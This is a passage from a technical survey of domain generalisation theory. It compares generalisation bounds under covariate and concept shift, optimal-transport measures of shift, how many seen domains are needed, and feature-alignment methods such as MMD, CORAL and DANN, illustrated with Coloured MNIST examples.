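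Ben-David and colleagues already had the same labelling term in their first theorem, next to the L1 divergence, ∫ |p_u − p_s|. They moved on from that theorem because they expected the labelling difference to be small in practice, and because nobody can estimate the L1 divergence reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For the 0–1 loss, the covariate term of Nguyen and colleagues is tighter than the one in that theorem, because it counts a change in frequency only where g is wrong. With the proportions reversed, their term is 0.8 and the L1 divergence is 1.6.

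The theorem of Zhao and colleagues is stated for any class of classifiers, but it requires one rich enough to contain the labelling functions. The class with only "always 0" and "always 1" is again an example. These two classifiers disagree everywhere, so the divergence between any two domains is zero. With the proportions reversed, the formula would limit the risk of "always 0" to 0.1, but the true risk is 0.9. In the bound with λ, the joint error compensates for a class that is not rich enough.

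If the hypothesis class is rich enough, the explicit comparison can give a much tighter bound than the version with λ. In Coloured MNIST, with the pooled seen data as the seen domain and colour as the only feature, the classifier's error rate is 0.15 in the seen domain and 0.90 in the unseen one. The probability of each label given the colour changes by 0.75, so the bound is 0.15 + 0 + 0.75 = 0.90, which equals the true error. With shape as the only feature, the bound is 0.25, which is also exact. The version with λ gives 1.10 for colour and 0.75 for shape. It ranks the two features correctly, but its bound for shape is three times the true error.

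Neither bound is always tighter. On the two-point example with both reversals, the bound of Zhao and colleagues is 1.9 for "always 0" and 1.8 for the seen labels, while the bound with λ is 1.1 and 1, respectively.

### An exact decomposition

An inequality loses the cancellations. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, keep them by proving an equality, at the price of stronger assumptions. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The model has to predict the exact label probabilities of the seen domain, given its features, and the features must cover the same region in both domains. Then

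R_u = R_s + KL + δ + μ

- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities in the unseen domain and those in the seen one, averaged over the unseen features. It measures the cost of using the wrong probabilities and is never negative.
- δ is the change in how uncertain the label is at the same features. It is negative if the label is more predictable in the unseen domain.
- μ is the change in average uncertainty that comes from the features alone, when ambiguous inputs become more or less common.

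KL and δ together make up the concept shift, and μ is the covariate shift. For colour as the only feature in Coloured MNIST, and with natural logarithms, the equation becomes

1.72 ≈ 0.42 + 1.40 − 0.10 + 0

The −0.10 appears because colour is slightly more informative about the label in the unseen domain than in the seen data, but the association is reversed.

Wu and colleagues also show that μ is at most the highest label uncertainty at any point in the seen domain times the total variation distance between the feature distributions (half their L1 divergence). If the features fully determine the label, covariate shift adds nothing to an ideal model's risk, however far the distributions move. This fits the success of pooled ERM on CS-CMNIST, where the labels have no noise. A real network's own errors add to this risk.

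Estimating KL and δ requires labels from the unseen domain, so the equation cannot be used to predict the risk there. Wu and colleagues conclude that unlabelled data from that domain cannot rule out this kind of failure.

### Where concept shift has no definite value

Every bound so far that compares labelling functions requires the values of both functions at the same point, which is a problem if one domain has no data there. Suppose that all seen inputs have Z = 0 and the label 0, and all unseen inputs have Z = 1 and the label 1. Then the unseen domain does not determine l_u(0), its label for inputs with Z = 0, because no such inputs occur in it.

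The concept term of Nguyen and colleagues is then 0 if we set l_u(0) = 0, and 1 if we set l_u(0) = 1. Their covariate term also contains l_u. For a classifier that always answers 0, the whole bound is 1 with the first choice and 3 with the second. The true risk is 1, so the theorem holds either way, but we chose the size of the concept shift and could not have measured it.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove in general that a conditional probability P(Y|X = x) is determined only where its own domain has data. Its average over another domain is therefore arbitrary if the other domain gives any weight to inputs outside that region. They direct this criticism at Zhao and colleagues, whose labelling term has this form. The problem is hard to avoid at the level of pixels, because hardly any photograph could pass for a pencil sketch.

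Wu and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They remark that mixing a tiny amount of Gaussian noise into each domain would make the assumption true. The noise would give every region some probability, but someone would still have to decide how to label the points it adds.

### Pairing nearby points

Chen and Xia compare labels at neighbouring points instead of at the same point. They find the neighbours with optimal transport, which rearranges the probability mass of the seen distribution into the unseen one with as little movement as possible. A transport plan γ specifies how much mass moves from each seen input x_s to each unseen input x_u, and the best plan mostly pairs inputs that are close together.

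Their measure of covariate shift is the cost of the best plan:

S_cov = min over γ of [average distance between x_s and x_u + β × relative entropy of γ]

The relative entropy measures how far the plan is from pairing inputs at random. Adding it makes the transport "entropic". When β is above zero, there is exactly one best plan, γ*, whereas ordinary optimal transport can have several. Chen and Xia recommend a small β because a larger one increases the cost.

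They then define concept shift as an average over the pairs in this plan:

S_cpt = average over γ* of W₁(P_s(Y|x_s), P_u(Y|x_u))

W₁ is the ordinary Wasserstein distance between two label distributions. For labels 0 and 1, it is the difference in the probability of 1. Each label distribution now comes from a point where its own domain has data, so S_cpt is always defined. S_cpt equals the labelling difference of Zhao and colleagues when P(X) is the same in both domains, β is zero, and each input has one fixed label.

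The resulting bound is

R_u(h) ≤ R_s(h) + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

where the three L's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. L_h limits the change in the classifier's output per unit of change in its input. L and L′ limit the change in the loss per unit of change in the label and in the prediction. The proof follows from the pairing. The losses on two paired examples differ by at most L times the distance between their labels plus L_h L′ times the distance between their inputs. Averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

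The loss no longer has to be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality, and the labels may be classes or numbers. Cross-entropy is also allowed if the predicted probabilities stay between some a and 1 − a. For a = 0.01, however, L′ is 100, so the bound multiplies even a small covariate shift by a large number.

On the two-point example, the plan is unique even with β = 0, and with the absolute error L and L′ are both 1. L_h is 0 for a classifier that always answers 0 and 1 for the one that reproduces the seen labels. This is how the four bounds compare:

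| Reversed; classifier | True unseen risk | Nguyen and colleagues | Ben-David and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and Xia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions; always 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labels; seen labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both; always 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Both; seen labels | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

Pairing does so well with both reversals because it accounts for the cancellation. The 80% of inputs that move from Z = 0 to Z = 1 keep the label 0, so they add nothing to S_cpt.

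However, the same mechanism changes the meaning of concept shift. When only the proportions are reversed, P(Y|Z) is identical in both domains, so there is no concept shift in the usual sense. But the plan pairs 80% of the inputs across the two points, where the labels differ, so S_cpt is 0.8. S_cpt includes any difference in labels between paired inputs, even when the same labelling rule applies in both domains and the labels differ only because the inputs do.

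### Estimates on real data

Chen and Xia turn their theory into an algorithm, DataShifts, which estimates both shifts and the bound from samples. It needs labelled data from the unseen domain, so developers cannot use it to anticipate errors in a domain without labels. Those who have labels can measure the error directly and would use DataShifts to diagnose where it comes from.

Estimating S_cov is difficult when there are many features. In high dimensions, two samples from the same distribution look far apart because no two points are close, and collecting more data reduces this distance very slowly. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each domain's sample in half. They measure the distance between halves of the same domain, which is due to chance alone, and subtract its square from the squared distance between the domains.

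The estimate of S_cpt is the average distance between the observed labels in each pair. It is accurate if the labels have no noise and too high otherwise. In Coloured MNIST with shape as the only feature, the true concept shift is zero. But the label does not match the shape 25% of the time, so two images of the same shape have different labels with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. If every pair matched in shape, the estimate would be about 0.375.

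Chen and Xia prove that both estimates converge as the sample sizes grow, with the estimate of S_cpt converging to its true value plus this excess. The guarantee for S_cov assumes β = 0, while the one for S_cpt assumes β > 0. The experiments on real data use β = 0.2, which the guarantee for S_cov does not cover.

In a synthetic test with ten features, they compared their bound with that of Zhao and colleagues. Both the labels and the model followed logistic regression, so they could evaluate the true labelling functions everywhere. Their bound became the tighter of the two as either kind of shift increased. They attribute this to the older bound's lack of a definition for concept shift, but the test does not show that, because the inputs in both domains were normally distributed. A normal distribution has positive density at every input, so the older bound's labelling term had a definite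 value throughout.

The first real data set came from a public competition to predict the stability of enzymes, expressed as a transition temperature. It has about 9,000 mutated enzymes from 180 families, and Chen and Xia treated each family as a domain. They trained a small network with 20 input features on the 60 families with the lowest error in a preliminary run, and tested it on each of the other 120. The estimated bounds were mostly tight, lying just above the actual errors.

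Most of the estimated shift between enzyme families was concept shift, which Chen and Xia blame for the competitors' poor results on new families. They may be right, but the estimate of concept shift, S_cpt, also grows when the plan pairs enzymes that are not very similar and when the measured temperatures are noisy. So the result does not prove that the same mutation would have a different effect in a different family.

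For images, they used Coloured MNIST and PACS, a collection of 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They measured shifts in the features just before the final layer (128 features for Coloured MNIST and 2,048 for PACS). They trained networks with pooled ERM, and with CORAL and MMD, which match feature distributions across the seen domains. They compared the estimated bound with the error in the unseen domain fifty times during each run.

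On Coloured MNIST, the bound followed the error closely, and both tended to be lower for CORAL and MMD. These lower values look surprising, since matching P(Z) does not encourage a network to rely on shape rather than colour. However, the experiments used each domain in turn as the unseen one, so the results include easier cases than the usual test, in which the correlation between colour and label reverses.

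On PACS, the estimated bound was much further above the actual error. This may be partly because the Lipschitz constants reflect the classifier's strongest possible response to a change in the features, and with 2,048 features most changes will produce a weaker response. The bound still rose and fell with the error within each training run, so it could help to compare two stages of the same run on PACS, but its value is a poor guide to how often the network is wrong.

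## When does agreement among seen domains carry over to an unseen one?

The bounds above involve the divergence between a seen domain and the unseen one, but a learner can only compare seen domains with each other. In domain adaptation, a popular method called the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns features from which a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell source data from target data. This is meant to lower the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The versions for domain generalisation instead make the seen domains hard to tell apart. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) point out in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* that the divergences between seen domains do not appear in that bound.

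Suppose, for example, that the inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 2 in one seen domain and between 2 and 4 in the other. One representation subtracts 2 once from every input above 2. Another keeps subtracting 2 until the result is 2 or less. Both align the seen domains perfectly, and their features there are identical, so no amount of data from those domains could distinguish them. But if the inputs in an unseen domain lie between 4 and 6, the first representation produces features between 2 and 4, where the classifier has had no training. The second produces features between 0 and 2, as in the seen domains.

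A feature can predict the label in every seen domain and still fail in an unseen one. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2021 conference paper by Ye, Xie and colleagues, gives an example with two classes of digits. In the seen domains, one class always has a red background and the other always has a blue one, but in the unseen domains the colours are swapped. A learner cannot tell from the seen data whether the task is to recognise digits or colours.

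A guarantee about an unseen domain needs an assumption that links it to the seen ones. Researchers usually assume either that all domains are random draws from a common source, or that the unseen domain is close to a mixture of the seen ones.

### Domains drawn at random

Blanchard and colleagues, and later Muandet and colleagues, assume that the seen domains and the unseen one are drawn independently from the same distribution over domains, often called a meta-distribution, much as examples are drawn from a distribution in ordinary learning theory. The more domains a learner has seen, the better its average risk on them predicts its expected risk on a new one.

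Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, object that nobody has rigorously constructed a meta-distribution on the infinite-dimensional space of all domains. This claim seems too strong, since Bayesian statisticians have long used distributions over distributions, such as the Dirichlet process. A more practical worry is that many benchmarks have only about four domains, and a set such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches is not a random sample of domains.

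Success on a few seen domains is weak evidence of success on an unseen one. Suppose a classifier, chosen in advance, fails in a fraction q of all domains. The probability that it succeeds in all of n randomly drawn domains is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it succeeds in three, we can rule out only values of q above 63% with 95% confidence. Ruling out values above 10% takes success in 29 domains.

In practice, a learner chooses its classifier after seeing the domains, so some candidates may do well on them by luck. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) work out how many domains are enough in that case. They assume only that some classifier in the class H has a reasonably low error, say 30%, in every domain; the domains need not resemble each other. The aim is to find a classifier whose error exceeds a threshold τ in at most a small fraction of domains. This is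 stricter than a low average error, because an average of 25% could mean 0% error in three quarters of the domains and 100% in the rest.

Min-max ERM picks the classifier with the lowest error in its worst seen domain. Pooled ERM can miss this classifier. For example, suppose one classifier has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 50% in the other half. Pooled ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%.

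On Coloured MNIST, the colour classifier's errors in the two seen domains are 10% and 20%, and the shape classifier's error is 25% in both, so min-max ERM would make the same mistake as pooled ERM and prefer colour. If a third seen domain were added in which colour matched the label 60% of the time, the colour classifier's worst error would rise to 40%, and min-max ERM would switch to shape. Pooled ERM would still prefer colour, with an average error of 23%.

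The number of domains that min-max ERM needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. For an error threshold τ and a margin α, the class H shatters a set of domains if, however we split the set in two, some classifier in H has an error below τ − α in every domain of one part and above τ in every domain of the other. Success in some of these domains is then no evidence about the others. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that H can shatter. If the only classifiers in H are one that uses shape and one that uses colour, d is at most 1, because shattering two domains requires four classifiers, one for each way of splitting them.

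Dwork and colleagues prove that, with n seen domains and probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of domains in which min-max ERM fails is at most of the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

This assumes enough examples from each seen domain to estimate every classifier's error there, and a classifier in H that beats τ everywhere by slightly more than α. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, with a lower limit on the failure rate of order (d + log(1/δ))/n for a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter threshold. Doubling the number of domains therefore roughly halves this limit. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many domains a particular benchmark needs.

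The domain shattering dimension d is at most on the order of the VC dimension of H times log(1/α), so any class that is learnable within one domain is also learnable across domains, given enough domains. This upper bound is very large for a large neural network, but d can be much smaller. If all the domains are sufficiently similar with respect to H, d is 1.

### Unseen domains close to a mixture

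Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, prove a bound that depends on how close the unseen domain is to a mixture of the seen ones, not on how the unseen domain was drawn. A mixture takes a share πᵢ of its inputs from seen domain i, and the set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the seen domains. A mixture of photographs and paintings contains some of each, but no images in a style halfway between the two.

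The bound is

R_u(h) ≤ Σᵢ πᵢRᵢ(h) + γ + ε + min{ E_π|f_π − f_u|, E_u|f_π − f_u| }

- Σᵢ πᵢRᵢ(h) is the risk in the seen domains, weighted as in the mixture closest to the unseen domain.
- γ is the divergence between the unseen domain and that mixture.
- ε is the largest divergence between any two seen domains.
- The last term is the average difference between the labelling functions of the mixture and the unseen domain, as in the bound of Zhao and colleagues.

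The lemma behind ε is that if no two seen domains are further apart than ε, then no two mixtures of them are either. This holds because the probability that a mixture gives to any region is a weighted average of the probabilities that the seen domains give it.

If the unseen domain is a mixture of the seen domains, γ is zero. If all domains also share one labelling function, only the seen risk and ε remain. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that training should make the seen domains hard to distinguish, which lowers ε. They also recommend collecting varied domains, so that the unseen one is more likely to fall inside their convex hull.

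CS-CMNIST, the covariate-shift version of Coloured MNIST, lets us put numbers on the terms. Shape and colour agree in 90% and 80% of images in the seen domains and in 10% in the unseen one. The closest mixture consists entirely of the 80% domain. If we measure divergence as the largest difference in probability, without the factor of 2, the bound becomes:

| Term | Colour classifier | Shape classifier |
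|---|---|---|
| Weighted seen risk | 0.2 | 0 |
| γ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ε | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Labelling difference | 0 | 0 |
| Bound | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| True unseen risk | 0.9 | 0 |

The bound for the shape classifier is far too high because γ and ε measure how far apart the domains are, whether or not that distance affects the classifier. The bound for the colour classifier would be exact without ε.

The ε term is never necessary. The risk in a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the seen risks, so we can treat the closest mixture as a single seen domain and apply Zhao and colleagues' bound to it, using the mixture's own labelling function. If the unseen domain is a mixture of the seen ones in both inputs and labels, its risk cannot exceed the highest seen risk, even without alignment. The bound with ε is therefore a weaker argument for alignment than it appears to be.

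Albuquerque and colleagues also note that the labelling difference is zero under covariate shift, which most applications assume. But even when covariate shift holds for the inputs, the labelling difference can be nonzero for the features. With colour as the only feature in CS-CMNIST, γ and ε are both zero, but the labelling difference is 0.75 if the reference mixture is the pooled seen data.

Sicilia and colleagues extend the bound to a larger set of reference distributions:

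R_u(h) ≤ λ_w + Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(h) + ½ min over S in O of d(S, P_u) + ½ max over i, j of d(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)

Here d is the HΔH-divergence of Ben-David and colleagues, the weights wᵢ are fixed in advance, and λ_w is the weighted average of the joint errors between each seen domain and the unseen one. The set O can contain any distribution S whose weighted average divergence from the seen domains is no larger than the largest divergence between two seen domains. These distributions include all mixtures, along with some distributions that are not mixtures.

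Their example uses threshold classifiers and the two seen domains from the start of this section, with inputs between 0 and 2 and between 2 and 4. A domain with inputs spread evenly between 1 and 3 qualifies for O but is not a mixture, because every mixture has half of its inputs below 1 or above 3. If this is the unseen domain, its divergence from the nearest mixture is 1, and the seen domains have the maximum divergence from each other, 2. The two divergence terms therefore add to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if O contains only mixtures, and to 0 + 1 = 1 with the larger set. The larger set gives a tighter bound, but neither bound rules out any error rate.

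The proof first applies the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to each seen domain and takes the weighted average. The only divergences in this tighter bound are those between the seen domains and the unseen one, which contribute 0.5 in the example. The proof then goes through S, which loosens the bound but introduces the divergences between seen domains, the only ones that a learner can reduce. Reducing them lowers an upper limit on the distance to the unseen domain, but not necessarily the distance itself.

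### Invariance and diversity

Under both mixture-based bounds, the seen domains should be similar, to keep the divergences between them small, but also varied, so that some reference distribution is close to the unseen domain.

Sicilia and colleagues describe this tension geometrically by drawing a ball around each seen domain, with a radius equal to the largest divergence between any two seen domains. As a DANN aligns the domains, the radius shrinks. The region where all the balls overlap can then shrink too, and the unseen domain may end up outside it. With perfect alignment, the overlap contains only distributions that H cannot distinguish from the seen ones. Sicilia and colleagues therefore add a step to DANN that keeps the seen domains varied during training.

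Wang and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because these bounds treat all features alike. They divide features into three types:

- Invariant features have the same distribution in all domains, seen and unseen.
- Spuriously invariant features have the same distribution in all seen domains but a different one in some unseen domain.
- Variant features differ between seen domains.

Their example of a spuriously invariant feature is colour. Every seen domain contains only black cats and white dogs, while the unseen domain contains white cats and black dogs. Aligning the seen domains does not require removing colour, because colour does not differ between them.

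The bound of Wang and colleagues gives each type its own terms:

R_u(h) ≤ Σᵢ πᵢRᵢ(h) + L(⅓D₁ + ⅓D₂ + ⅓BS + C)

- D₁ is the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest reference distribution, and D₂ is the largest distance between two seen domains. Both count only variant features.
- B is the largest difference in the density of the spuriously invariant features between the unseen domain and the seen ones. S measures how strongly a classifier in H can respond to these features.
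- C is the difference between labelling functions, and L is a constant that converts prediction error into loss.

Aligning the seen domains reduces D₁ and D₂. Data augmentation, which creates artificial domains from the seen ones, can reduce S. For example, if an artificial domain adds white cats, colour varies across domains and alignment can remove it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Augmentation that changes only features that already varied does not change S and may increase D₂.

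Alignment is less safe than the bound suggests. Wang and colleagues prove that perfect alignment reduces D₁ to zero, because no variant features remain. But by their definition, a feature is spuriously invariant if it matches across the seen domains after alignment and differs in the unseen one. The representation that subtracts 2 only once produces such a feature. The error may therefore move from D₁ to the term with B and S.

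Another problem is that the definitions compare each feature's overall distribution and ignore the label. If there are as many cats as dogs, half of the animals are black in every domain, including the unseen one, so colour counts as an invariant feature. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which red squares and blue circles swap colours in the unseen domain. They call colour spuriously invariant because its distribution within each shape changes. Under the definitions as written, however, shape and colour are both invariant. If these are the only features, every term of the bound is zero for a classifier that uses colour, even though it gets every unseen image wrong. The example and the bound are consistent only if we compare features within each class.

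The theory also assumes that the invariant features alone determine the label. Shape alone determines the label in CS-CMNIST, but not in the original Coloured MNIST. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real labels may also depend on domain-specific cues.

They tested the value of diversity on three image collections: Digits-DG (four sets of digits in different styles), PACS and Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object in four styles). Each domain in turn was the unseen one. They used MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of images from different domains inside the network, and counted each pair of blended domains as one new domain. This is the accuracy on the unseen domain, averaged over the four choices:

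| Domains in training | Digits-DG | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no MixStyle) | 62.3% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| 4 (one pair blended) | 71.9% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| 6 (all three pairs blended) | 78.1% | 79.3% | 62.8% |

The gains are large for digits and small for Office-Home, where results were slightly worse on two of the four unseen domains with one blended pair than with none. The six-domain setting also applies MixStyle to images from all three seen domains instead of two, so the number of domains may not be the only reason for the improvement.

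Another experiment combined MixStyle with a penalty on the optimal transport distance between the seen domains. In most cases, each method alone narrowed the gap between unseen-domain error and training error, and the combination narrowed it further. But neither method alone made much difference when the unseen domain was MNIST or Office-Home's product images. When it was PACS's photographs, the penalty widened the gap and raised the training error considerably. Wang and colleagues suspect that aligning the domains destroyed information about the classes. The gap is also an imperfect measure, since a method can reduce it by fitting the training data less well.

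Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, from the network's features, which seen domain an image came from. With pooled ERM, the estimated divergence stayed at its maximum throughout training. If H can express such classifiers, the mixture-based bounds allow any error rate on an unseen domain for these networks, although pooled ERM still classified 75% of unseen PACS images correctly.

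### Limits on how much a feature may change

Ye and colleagues compare features within each class, which avoids the problem with the cats and dogs. They assume that the classes are equally common in every domain. The variation of a feature φ over a set of domains E is the largest difference in its distribution between two domains, for the same label:

V(φ, E) = max over y, e, e′ of ρ(P_e(φ|y), P_e′(φ|y))

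where ρ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. The informativeness of φ measures how well it separates the classes. For each pair of classes, it takes the distance between the feature's distributions in the domain where they are closest, and then averages over the pairs.

The link to unseen domains is an expansion function s, which limits how much variation may grow. A problem is learnable if every sufficiently informative feature satisfies

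V(φ, all domains) ≤ s(V(φ, seen domains))

The function must be increasing, never fall below its argument, and approach zero as the variation between seen domains does. An informative feature that does not vary between the seen domains must therefore not vary in the unseen ones either. This requirement does not apply to uninformative features, which may be stable in the seen domains by chance.

Coloured MNIST meets this condition. In total variation distance, colour has a variation of 0.1 across the seen domains, where it agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and 0.8 across all three, where agreement ranges from 90% to 10%. Given the label, the distribution of any other feature computed from shape and colour also depends linearly on how often colour matches the label, so its variation grows by the same factor of eight and s(x) = 8x works for all of these features. Shape has no variation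 across the three domains.

If colour matched the label equally often in both seen domains, its seen variation would be zero but its overall variation would be nonzero, so no expansion function could exist. The example with red and blue backgrounds is unlearnable for this reason. In Coloured MNIST, the 10-point difference between the seen domains is enough to make the problem learnable.

Ye and colleagues then bound the gap between a model's risk in the worst of all domains and its risk in the worst seen domain. For a linear classifier on top of the features, the gap is at most a constant times s(V), where V is the largest variation across seen domains of any normalised linear combination of the features. They include combinations because two joint distributions can differ completely even if each feature has the same distribution in both, as with shape and colour in Wang and colleagues' example.

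For a general classifier, the bound is proportional to s(V) raised to the power a²/(a + d)², where d is the number of features and a describes how quickly their distributions tail off. If a equals d, the power is ¼, so when s(x) = 8x, the variation V must fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound. Ye and colleagues also construct problems in which the gap is at least proportional to s(V), so no general theorem could remove the dependence on the expansion function s. But developers can't calculate s without the unseen domains, so they have to assume a value for it.

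### Do more varied domains help pooled ERM?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that larger differences between the seen domains bring pooled ERM closer to a predictor that works in every domain. If so, this might explain why pooled ERM sometimes does as well as specialised methods.

They begin with a linear example. A stable feature z₁ helps to cause the number y, and a spurious feature z₂ is a noisy copy of y:

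y = kz₁ + ε₁, z₂ = y + ε₂

where k is a constant, ε₁ has variance b and ε₂ has variance c. The best linear prediction of y gives weight kc/(b + c) to z₁ and b/(b + c) to z₂. The noisier the spurious feature, the less the model relies on it.

In the simulations, b is 1, and c takes the values 1 to 3 in one data set and 1 to 30 in another, with one domain for each value. Pooled ERM came closer to the true relation on the set with 30 domains. The formula predicts this, since the average c rises from 2 to 15.5 and the weight on z₂ falls from 0.33 to 0.06. But a single domain with c = 15.5 would produce the same weight, so the improvement comes from the noise in z₂ and does not require the domains to differ.

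Zheng and Teng also give two theorems that bound the fraction of domains where an estimated classifier is far from the right one. The bound shrinks as α, a cap on the divergence between domains, grows. The theorems cannot establish that shift is beneficial, because α is only a cap and identical domains satisfy any value of it. They also don't require the estimate to fit the training data, so they would apply even to a classifier that is always wrong.

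On Coloured MNIST, Zheng and Teng compared the usual seen domains with a pair in which colour matches the label 90% and 50% of the time. With the new pair, pooled ERM's accuracy rose from 28.3% to 49.5% on the unseen domain but fell from 83.6% to 76.3% on the 90% domain. As they lowered the match in the second domain from 80% to 45% in small steps, accuracy on the unseen domain rose to 56%. A network trained on greyscale images scored 64.5% on that domain.

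The improvement is real, but differences between domains cannot cause it, because pooled ERM ignores domain labels and depends only on the merged data. Merging equal amounts of data from two domains where colour matches the label 90% and 50% of the time gives exactly the same distribution as merging two identical domains where it matches 70% of the time. At 70%, colour predicts the label less accurately than shape, which is right 75% of the time.

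Only a method that uses domain labels can benefit from differences between the seen domains. Suppose that colour matches the label 90% of the time in one seen domain and 70% in the other. Merging these domains gives the same data as merging two domains at 80%, and pooled ERM uses colour in both cases. Min-max ERM uses colour when both domains are at 80%, but uses shape when they differ, because colour's error in the worse domain rises to 30%.

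## What does matching feature distributions across domains achieve?

Covariate alignment is the most direct use of domain labels. It trains the representation f so that its features have the same distribution in every seen domain. Most methods minimise

classification loss + λ × mismatch

where the mismatch is an estimate of how much P(Z) differs between the seen domains, and λ sets how much it counts. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, explain why the classification loss has to be there: without it, the network could send every input to a single point and have no mismatch at all.

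### Comparing similarities and covariances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pairs of examples. It uses a kernel k(z, z′), a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two domains,

MMD² = mean k within domain 1 + mean k within domain 2 − 2 × mean k between the domains

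If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a pair from different domains is on average as similar as a pair from the same domain, so the terms cancel and MMD² is 0. If a single feature is always 0 in one domain and always 1 in the other, and σ is 1, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.79.

A training step with MMD goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from each seen domain and compute their features.
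2. Compute the classification loss on all of them.
3. Compute MMD² for every pair of seen domains and take the average.
4. Add λ times this average to the classification loss, and adjust the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, changes only the third step. It computes the covariance matrix C of the d features in each batch, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The mismatch between two domains is then

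(1 / 4d²) ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Take Coloured MNIST with shape and colour as the two features, each coded as +1 or −1. Both have variance 1 in both seen domains, but their covariance is 0.4 in one and 0.3 in the other. The mismatch is (0.1² + 0.1²) / 16 = 0.00125. Dropping either feature reduces it to zero, and the classification loss favours keeping colour.

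CORAL and an earlier method that matched only the means of the features can each detect differences that the other misses, although Sun and Saenko describe CORAL as more powerful. For example, adding 5 to every feature in one domain changes the means but not the covariances, so a CORAL loss of zero stays at zero. MMD with the kernel above detects both kinds of difference, because it is zero only if the whole distributions are equal, but a batch gives only a rough estimate of it.

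Sun and Saenko developed CORAL for domain adaptation and tested it on 31 kinds of office object in images from three sources. With CORAL, the network averaged 72.1% accuracy on the target, compared with 70.1% without adaptation. For one of the six source–target pairs, they also tracked the distance between the covariances, which grew at least 100 times larger without the penalty. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies the same loss to gamma-ray spectra.

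### Training against a domain classifier

DANN measures the mismatch with its discriminator rather than a fixed formula. Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for one source domain and one target domain (*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, 2015). With several seen domains, the discriminator outputs one probability per domain, and its loss is the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct domain.

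Each training step changes the three parts of the model in different directions:

- The discriminator's weights move so as to lower the discriminator's loss.
- The classifier's weights move so as to lower the classification loss.
- The representation's weights move so as to lower the classification loss minus λ times the discriminator's loss.

The representation therefore learns to keep what predicts the label and remove what identifies the domain. Ganin and colleagues do this in one ordinary training pass by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the representation and the discriminator. The layer passes the features forward unchanged. On the way back, it flips the sign of the gradient, which determines the direction each weight moves.

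With two equally weighted domains and a perfect discriminator, the discriminator's loss in bits is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the feature distributions, so training DANN in effect pushes this divergence down. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A real discriminator may be too weak to tell the domains apart even when their features still differ. Ganin and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantee requires a discriminator that can express every function the label classifier can.

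### When matching works

Ganin and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target domain is the same pair of crescents rotated by 35°. A plain network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but made errors on the target, whereas DANN classified both correctly.

Matching P(Z) works here because the classes are equally common in both domains and each crescent still lies near its counterpart after a small rotation. The mismatch penalty does not measure how the shift relates to the labels. If the rotation were 180° about the centre of the figure, each crescent would land where the other had been, and the inputs would match perfectly before any training but with the opposite labels.

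On real data the benefit was smaller. Ganin and colleagues trained networks on Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books, and used them to predict whether reviews of another type were positive. DANN beat a plain network in nine of the twelve pairings of product types, but its average accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points higher.

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, prove a guarantee for the favourable case. They treat the domain D as a random variable and measure shift by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The total shift then splits exactly into a covariate part and a concept part:

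I(X, Y; D) = I(X; D) + I(Y; D | X)

The same identity holds with the features Z in place of X. Let R(g) be the risk of a classifier g averaged over all possible domains, and R_u(g) its risk in the unseen one. For a loss between 0 and M that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, they show that

P(R_u(g) − R(g) ≥ ε) ≤ (M / ε√2) √I(Z; D) + 2L* / ε

where L* is the lowest average risk that any single function of the features can achieve across all domains. If the features have the same distribution in every domain and one rule on them is always right, both terms are zero, so the unseen risk cannot exceed the average.

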